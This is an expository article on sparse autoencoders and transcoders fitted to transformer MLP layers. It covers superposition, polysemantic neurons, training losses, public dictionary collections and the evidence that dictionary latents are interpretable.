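# Sparse dictionary learning on transformer MLP activations: what it finds and what it misses

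## What an MLP layer computes and why its neurons can be hard to read

Sparse dictionary learning methods rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions picked from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, so that a person could see what the model represents at a given moment and perhaps change it. Much of this work concerns the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold roughly two thirds of the parameters in a standard language model. Researchers developed these methods because much of the field thought that reading an MLP layer's neurons one at a time was close to hopeless.

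### The layer as a sum of vectors

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. The model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

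Inside an MLP layer sits a wide row of hidden units, the neurons. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of its input weights $w_i$ with the (normalised) stream vector $x$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation $a_i$. Leaving out bias terms, the whole layer then computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i} a_i v_i ,\qquad a_i=\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

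Each $v_i$ is fixed by training and is the same for every input. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) calls it an MLP vector. The input sets only the activations, which determine how much of each vector the layer adds to the stream at a given token. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a 768-dimensional stream and 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has about 37,000 MLP vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this way of analysing the sum, notes that only a few terms carry a large weight on any one token.

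In older models $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent open models, among them Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, use a gated version called SwiGLU, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recounts. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is a product:

$$a_i=\text{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

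Swish is a smoothed ReLU, so the first factor works roughly as a switch and the second sets the activation's size and sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a hypothetical example: a neuron's gate weights match "a verb should come next", and its other input weights match "the next word is *review*". The neuron's activation stays near zero unless the context suggests a verb. When it does, the neuron adds $v_i$ if the stream already leans towards *review* and subtracts $v_i$ if the stream leans away. Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, which weakly reverses this behaviour. The layer's output is still a sum of activations times MLP vectors, but one gated neuron can push the prediction in opposite directions.

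### Reading and testing one neuron

The usual first step is to collect the passages on which a neuron is most active and look for what they share. That covers the input side. For the output side there is vocabulary projection: multiply the MLP vector by the unembedding matrix $E$ and sort the tokens by score. This works because everything involved is linear. Ignoring normalisation,

$$E(x+a_i v_i)=Ex+a_i\,Ev_i ,$$

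so the neuron shifts each token's score by its activation times a fixed number. For one GPT-2 vector, Geva and colleagues found *drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar* and *sushi* among the top tokens.

Most lists are less tidy. Geva and colleagues had graduate students inspect the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 vectors and mark any pattern that at least four tokens shared. About 37% of the tokens fit some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The projection therefore carries information, but people also find patterns in random vectors, so a few related words at the top of a list are weak evidence by themselves.

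Projection also ignores what later layers do with the vector. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine in *Circuits Updates*, tries to account for this by using the model's averaged derivatives to map intermediate layers to tokens. The sign of the activation also matters for gated neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token *John* both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so only when its activation is negative, so *John* is at the bottom of the neuron's token list.

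Projection gives a prediction from the weights, which has to be tested by intervening on the model. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ablated neurons that are active on French text in Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating a single neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.2%. This small effect doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is unrelated to French, because other neurons may have much the same function, and the larger model has about 524,000 neurons to the smaller one's 12,000.

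Steering instead adds or amplifies a unit's contribution. Geva and colleagues raised the weight of only ten MLP vectors in GPT-2, chosen for what they promote, and the toxicity of the generated text fell by almost half.

### Neurons with several unrelated jobs

These tools are most useful for monosemantic neurons, which respond to one recognisable thing. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, trained a small one-layer transformer and found a neuron in it that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active doesn't tell us which kind of text it is responding to, and ablating it disturbs the model's processing of all four kinds.

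Polysemanticity is also easy to miss. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that is active on the second word of "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. Of its 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens, 16 were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would conclude that the neuron responds to one German word family. Proving that a neuron is monosemantic is just as hard, because one would have to rule out every rare input that might also activate it. Even the French neurons are active on French names in English text.

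Ideally, a neuron would stand for a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents and uses. The field has no settled definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans could recognise the property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, do not require this, because a network may use properties that nobody yet understands. They define a feature as anything to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. Under both definitions, *cat* and *car* are features, and a blend of the two is not.

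Researchers usually assume that each feature $j$ corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a vector $d_j$. When several features are present with strengths $f_j$, the activation vector is approximately $\sum_j f_j d_j$. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which $d_j$ points along that neuron's axis. Unlike the residual stream, an MLP layer has special axes, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This gives some reason to expect features to align with neurons.

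### How three features can share two neurons

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a minimal example with two neurons and three features. The neurons can have negative activations, as gated neurons do. The features' directions lie 120° apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's readout is the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero.

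| Features present, each at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Strengths read back (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, its reading is exact. The other two directions each read −0.5, an interference that setting negative values to zero removes. When two features are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and the result is the same as when no feature is present. Both neurons are polysemantic because neuron 1 takes a nonzero value for every feature and neuron 2 does so for B and C.

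How much error sharing neurons causes depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on about 3 tokens in 10,000, and the features are recovered incorrectly only on those tokens. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and dropped C would lose C on 100 tokens in 10,000. If each feature were present on half of all tokens, two or more would coincide on half of all tokens, and sharing would work poorly.

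Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the required regime as one with far fewer features active at once than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

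Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real language models. Some of the best early evidence that language models use superposition came from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to either word alone. Each neuron also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But these other phrases differ between neurons, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Two-word phrases are well suited to superposition because there are very many of them and the current token can complete only one at a time.

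Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemanticity alone does not prove it. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause. Suppose there is a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron is on for one feature only, the lowest possible average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the lowest is ln 2, about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from each cause.

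### From superposition to dictionaries

If superposition is the main cause, the features are still present as directions that don't line up with the neuron axes, and they are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. One can often recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. So one can train a second, wider network to find a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, has a direction and an activation, and the tests already described can be used to check whether it matches any feature of the model. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, found a latent that is active on Arabic script. Its vocabulary projection favoured Arabic characters, and subtracting its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also steered the model by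 holding the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, to check that the output changed as expected from the label.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained language models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata seriously challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples and that most neurons in modern models have one main job. The next month, inneratom-ai replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, but did not test whether most neurons have one main job, leaving that to a later study. The reply instead measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. That number rises with model size, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. If Cammarata is right, dictionaries separate features that were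 already mostly separate, and researchers need to show that dictionary latents improve on the neurons they were meant to replace.

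## How a sparse dictionary is fitted to an MLP layer

The most common way to learn such a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network with a single hidden layer. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activation vectors at one place in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active latents. The language model's weights stay fixed.

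### The autoencoder and its loss

Let $h$ be the vector to rebuild. The SAE computes an activation $z_j$ for each latent, then adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

$$z_j=\text{ReLU}(e_j\cdot h+b_j),\qquad \hat h=c+\sum_j z_j\,\hat d_j .$$

The encoder weights $e_j$ determine when latent $j$ is active, the decoder direction $\hat d_j$ is what it contributes, and $b_j$ and $c$ are biases. The hat on $\hat d_j$ marks it as an estimate, since it may or may not match a direction $d_j$ that the model uses. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

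$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 norm of the activations, because none of them is negative, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller sum. Bricken and colleagues used a loss of this form, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

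The L1 norm stands in for the number of active latents, known as L0, which training aims to keep small. L0 doesn't change when an activation moves slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The L1 norm does provide a useful gradient, but the SAE could halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1.

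Shrinkage is harder to avoid. Suppose a vector lies exactly 3 units along one latent's direction and $\lambda=1$. The loss is $(3-z)^2+z$, which is lowest at $z=2.5$, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength.

TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the K largest activations on each token, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error alone. K is commonly between 32 and 150, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The drawbacks are that a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one, and that a latent may be zeroed only because others are stronger. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both after training by replacing the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, set so that K latents are active on average.

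JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents, and because that count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose this version in *Gemma Scope* because it gave slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity. The table applies each rule to a hypothetical token on which four latents have encoder outputs of 5, 2, 1 and 0.3 and all the others are negative.

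| Version | Latents that stay active | What the loss adds to the squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5, 2, 1, 0.3 | λ × the sum of the activations |
| TopK with K = 2 | 5, 2 | nothing |
| JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 | 5, 2, 1 | λ × the number of active latents |

Barez and colleagues warn that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably make a dictionary more useful for other tasks.

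Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors because more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. Their model had 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, though they mostly studied one with 4,096. During training, some latents stopped activating on any input, so the researchers periodically reset them to match vectors that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

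### When one direction is cheaper than two

If a layer has two neurons and an input gives both an activation of 3, then $h=(3,3)$. A dictionary with the unit directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild this vector exactly with an activation of 3 on each latent, for an L1 norm of 6. A dictionary with a single unit direction along (1, 1), about (0.71, 0.71), can also rebuild it exactly, with one activation of $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the smaller L1 norm gives the single direction a lower loss. Counting active latents also favors the single direction, which uses one latent instead of two, and a TopK SAE with K = 1 could rebuild the vector exactly only with that direction.

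Whether the single direction is the right description depends on how later layers use the two neurons. One neuron might represent French text and the other recipes. If later layers use them separately, the diagonal latent, which someone would probably label "French recipes", is a product of the penalty. If later layers respond only to the combination, the diagonal latent is the better unit. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the activation vectors.

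The diagonal also gives a lower penalty when the two neurons are unequally active. The penalty for the vector (3, 1) is 4 with the two axis directions, but 3.41 with an activation of 2 on the first axis and 1.41 on the diagonal. Adding a diagonal latent therefore lowers the penalty on every input where both neurons are active. In a small dictionary that latent would have to displace a more useful one, but a large dictionary has room for it.

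In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list as an open problem whether SAEs trained on language models learn spurious combinations of independent features, as SAEs in toy models do. They also trained some of their dictionaries for a short final phase on a loss that includes the change in the language model's predictions, which brings in some information about what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving that information out, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on its label.

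### Why the method should work, and where it could fail

The argument for expecting an SAE to find a model's features has four premises: features are directions in activation space; there are more of them than neurons, so the dictionary must be wider than the layer; each input uses only a few of them; and, under these conditions, the sparsest accurate reconstruction recovers the directions. The goal, as Cunningham and colleagues state it, is that if every activation vector is a sparse sum $\sum_j f_j d_j$ of unknown directions, then for each $d_j$ the dictionary contains a latent whose direction is close to it.

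Many features seem to be directions, but not all. Barez and colleagues cite linear classifiers that detect many concepts from activations, and experiments where steering along a single direction changes behaviour as expected. They also cite a growing list of counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation in some settings. If a model arranged the days of the week around a circle, no single direction would stand for the day. An SAE could still rebuild the circle from several latents, each covering an arc, and its low reconstruction error would not reveal that the approximation had failed.

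The premise that features outnumber neurons is called the superposition hypothesis. Cammarata disputes it, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also puts it in doubt, arguing that many learned latents are "neurons in disguise". Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of these methods can't settle the question.

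Sparsity is plausible for a feature such as Arabic script, which is absent from most text, but less plausible for one such as "this text is in English", which a model might represent on most tokens. A sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from learning latents for such common features. McDougall and colleagues added a further penalty on latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens from their residual-stream dictionaries. If a dictionary trained this way has no common latents, that is not evidence that the model lacks common features.

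The inference that the sparsest reconstruction is the correct one is the weakest part of the argument, because it can fail even when the other premises hold. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental results in which an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. According to Barez and colleagues, the classical guarantees require those directions to be close to perpendicular. When directions overlap heavily, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and Barez and colleagues consider heavy overlap likely in language models. They also report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match. At most one of two such dictionaries can be the complete list of the model's features. In the earlier example of three features that cancel out on two neurons, the sparsest accurate reconstruction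 of the resulting zero vector uses no latents.

An SAE estimates each vector's feature activations in one pass through its encoder, whereas older dictionary methods, such as semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, solve for them by optimisation. The SAE doesn't find the sparsest reconstruction. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker SAE method because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model can't access, since each layer of the model, like the encoder, has only a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

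### Activations, output or the whole map

Researchers can train an SAE on an MLP layer's neuron activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. Each latent's direction then shows which neurons it involves. Most of the larger public dictionaries instead reconstruct the layer's output.

The output is a linear function of the activations, so any direction over the neurons corresponds to an output direction, but different activation patterns can give the same output. There are many such patterns in the smallest GPT-2, where each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as output dimensions. An SAE trained on the output is unaffected by the differences between them. This is useful if only the layer's effect on the rest of the model matters, but the layer's own MLP vectors are then an alternative to the SAE, because they already form a dictionary for the output, with more directions than the output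 has dimensions.

Neither of these SAEs describes how the layer computes its output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the difficulty with a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and another latent after it. An intervention on one passage may show that the surname latent helps activate the later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether a Polish surname in a different passage would have no effect. The two latents are connected through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input.

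A transcoder takes the map from input to output as its target. It receives the layer's input $x$ and has to predict the layer's output:

$$z_j=\text{ReLU}(e_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=c+\sum_j z_j\,\hat d_j ,$$

$$\text{loss}=\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in what it is trained to reconstruct. It has the same form as an ordinary MLP layer, but it is much wider and far fewer of its units are active at once. It can therefore replace the original layer in the model.

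Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, replacing a layer with its transcoder damaged the model's predictions no more than replacing the layer's output with an SAE reconstruction did. However, they tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They also inspected 50 random latents of each kind from one Pythia layer, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Transcoder latents were therefore not noticeably harder to interpret, but the difference is too small to show much more.

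### Reading links from the weights

The main advantage of transcoders is that the links between latents in different layers become simple. Suppose latent $j$ is active in one layer. Its contribution $z_j\hat d_j$ goes into the residual stream and stays there as one term of a sum. A latent $k$ in a later layer's transcoder takes the dot product of its encoder weights $e'_k$ with the whole sum. Ignoring normalisation, the part due to latent $j$ is

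$$z_j\,(\hat d_j\cdot e'_k).$$

Only $z_j$ depends on the input. The dot product contains only trained weights, so it is the same for every text. If it equals 0.5 and latent $j$ has activation 4, latent $j$ adds 2 to the encoder output of latent $k$. This works for transcoders because each latent spans the whole MLP layer, including its nonlinearity. For a pair of SAE latents, the corresponding factor is a derivative through all the neurons in between, which has to be recomputed for each input.

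The same calculation can also link a latent to the vocabulary. Multiplying the latent's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings scores how strongly each token would directly activate it, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top-scoring tokens were *oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko* and *kowski*, mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames. For links between token positions, the calculation also includes the weights of the attention head that carries the information, with the head's attention pattern held fixed.

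Dunefsky and colleagues tried the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already traced neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a two-digit number greater than 37. The earlier researchers had found that the MLP layer with index 10 was important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues picked out the latents in that layer's transcoder whose activations varied most across all 100 versions of the prompt, with start years from 1700 to 1799. They then used the weights to compute which first-layer latents had the strongest links to these through one attention head. The top de-embedding tokens of those first-layer latents included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

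Vocabulary projection showed that the most variable latents, each active for a certain range of starting years, raised the scores of the years that follow. Together, these few latents form a simple, approximate mechanism for favoring later years.

To see how compact this description was, the researchers kept the most variable latents, set the others to zero and measured how well the model still did the task. They did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the model did better with latents than with neurons. Adding the 24th latent caused a sharp drop because it raised the scores of all two-digit endings about equally, so the researchers also reported results without it. A few latents recovered most of the original performance, though the model did worse with even the full transcoder than with the real layer. The researchers used activations on the 100 prompts to choose which latents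 to examine, so the analysis didn't rely on the weights alone.

In a harder test, the researchers studied a latent whose behaviour they did not already know, without looking at any text that activated it. They traced its links back to earlier latents whose de-embeddings were semicolons, years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts confirmed it. They did a small number of such case studies and acknowledge that more systematic ones would strengthen their results.

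Weights alone can also mislead, because a large dot product means that one latent would activate another, but the two may never occur in the same text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that this kind of interference often made links computed for all inputs at once harder to interpret than links on a particular prompt. They still used the all-input links to work out how a model adds small numbers.

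### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 independent directions. A real MLP layer is not so restricted, and part of what it does is close to linear. Skip transcoders handle this part with an extra matrix that runs directly from input to output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x)=c+\sum_j z_j\,\hat d_j+W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

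Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder and tested it on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. With 32 active latents, an SAE on the layer's output raised the language model's loss by 1.10%, a plain transcoder by 1.23% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. They recommend that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and use skip transcoders. However, the skip matrix is dense and has no latents, so what the transcoder computes through it remains unexplained, and Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it to future work.

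Cross-layer transcoders are designed for features that persist through several layers. Separate transcoders for each layer may all need a latent for the same feature, and these near-copies clutter any account of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all latents at layers up to $\ell$, and researchers train the whole set together.

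Ameisen and colleagues trained such a transcoder on an 18-layer model and replaced all of the model's MLP layers with it. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, a higher share than separate transcoders achieved. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases don't inflate the figure. When they study one prompt, they add the remaining error back in and freeze the attention patterns, which makes the outputs match exactly. The transcoder may still reach the output in a different way from the original layers.

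The number of decoder matrices in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the model's depth. A model with 26 layers needs 26 decoders for separate transcoders and 351 for a cross-layer one. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a full set for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

### Public dictionaries

Few research groups can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a large model, so most work relies on a few public collections. The first Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. These are the main collections with dictionaries for every MLP layer:

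| Collection | Described by | Language models | SAEs on MLP outputs | Latents per SAE | Transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 131,000 | 2B only |
| Llama Scope (2024) | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 33,000 and 131,000 | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 256,000 | With and without skip matrix |

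Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models and dictionaries for the models' chat variants.

Most public resources for other models are transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists transcoders for the Qwen 3 models and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper's own TopK transcoders have been public since October 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the Qwen 3 transcoders to study how language models plan ahead.

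A dictionary trained on MLP outputs can leave the model's predictions almost intact and still miss much of what the layer does. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing an MLP output with its SAE reconstruction damaged the model's predictions less than doing the same to the residual stream, although the SAEs failed to reconstruct about the same share of the vector in both cases. They suspect this is because one MLP layer supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the total.

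## Evidence that sparse dictionaries find interpretable features

Researchers have to test separately whether a dictionary's latents stand for concepts, because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that they do. They use four different tests to decide whether to call a latent "interpretable."

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reads passages that activate the latent and rates how well one explanation fits them | The latent's activity has a recognisable pattern | Whether the model uses that pattern |
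| A language model writes an explanation, then a model predicts the latent's activity from it | The explanation carries information about when the latent is active | Whether the model uses the pattern, and whether a narrower explanation would fit better |
| Researchers choose a concept in advance and measure how well the latent detects it | The latent tracks the concept on the texts tested | Whether it still does so on other kinds of text |
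| Researchers ablate or amplify the latent and check the output against its label | The latent's direction affects what the model does | Whether the label covers everything the direction does |

Only the last test intervenes on the model. A latent that is active on every full stop and nowhere else would score very well on the other three, even if removing it had no effect on the model.

Most published comparisons rely on automated explanations, because a hundred thousand latents are too many for people to check by hand. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs. For each latent, the software collects 21-token passages: 12 around its highest activations, 7 sampled in proportion to activation, and 10 at random. A language model reads 15 of the active passages, with the activating tokens in brackets, and writes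 a short description. The other 14 passages, 4 active and 10 random, are used to score the description. This test is fairly easy because the random passages are mostly about unrelated topics. A latent that is active only on French recipes could get full marks with the overly broad label "French text".

### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made the first detailed case for SAEs in October 2023, mainly using a 4,096-latent dictionary for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their results describe 89% of that dictionary, because they left out 168 latents that were never active on 100 million tokens and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

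One of the researchers rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Polysemantic neurons often look monosemantic at their strongest activations, so he rated separate bands of activation strength, 412 bands from 162 units in all. He scored each band out of 14, based on his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the tokens that the unit promotes. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis.

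The gap is very large, but it is based on one tiny model and the judgments of one rater, who was also an author. Cammarata later claimed that most neurons in modern models have one main function, which suggests that the gap may be much smaller in other models.

Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated tests of interpretability. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each unit from 49 examples and used it to predict activations in 60 new ones. Its predictions correlated better with the real activations for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit would promote a given token. It averaged 74% correct for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

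The researchers looked much more closely at a few latents whose concepts a simple program could recognise. For the Arabic-script latent, the program estimated how much more likely a piece of text was to appear in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This 81% precision is about 600 times the base rate. Precision is only 25% where the latent is barely active, but 98% where its activation is above 5. The weak activations might be noise, or they might mean that the latent's direction is slightly off.

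Recall, the share of Arabic tokens on which the latent is active, is weaker. The latent often misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and when a character takes up two tokens, it is usually active only on the second. Other latents are active on the tokens it misses. Bricken and colleagues summarised precision and recall together as a correlation of 0.74 between the latent and the program's output, over 40 million tokens. Latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as text) had correlations of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers attribute the low base64 figure mostly to their program, which also counted hexadecimal strings as base64.

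No single neuron responds to Arabic as the Arabic latent does. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the researchers found only one Arabic passage among the top 20 examples for every neuron. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a dictionary to it, they found a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the original Arabic latent.

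Ablating the latent hurt the model's Arabic predictions across a wide range of activation strengths. The only tokens that the latent made less likely when active were punctuation marks that other scripts share. Because the SAE's training did not use the model's output, these effects are better evidence than the ratings are that the model uses the direction. However, this is an easy case, because a latent in a one-layer model affects the output almost linearly, with no later layers to complicate its effect.

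Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the whole dictionary captured by replacing the MLP activations with their reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21% as much as deleting the layer's contribution did, so the dictionary "recovers" 79%. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These percentages are probably too generous, because deleting the layer's contribution is so damaging. The researchers note in their appendix that they could reach similar figures by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. The percentages also count every latent, including those that nobody can interpret.

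### A second team, and the trouble with MLP layers

Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, using Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored latents with a protocol from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent from five passages, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token in ten others. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. SAE latents scored higher than individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis.

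The dictionary latents' advantage over the alternatives was large in early layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Even where the latents did better, their explanations were not necessarily good. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the fifth was labeled "legal terms and court case references".

They also tested whether a few latents could account for a particular behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands someone a snack, a language model predicts "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the latents' activations and copied some of them into the original run. They had to copy fewer latents than PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. But when they used the sparsest dictionaries, the predictions never got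 as close, no matter how many latents they copied, because those dictionaries' reconstructions were less accurate.

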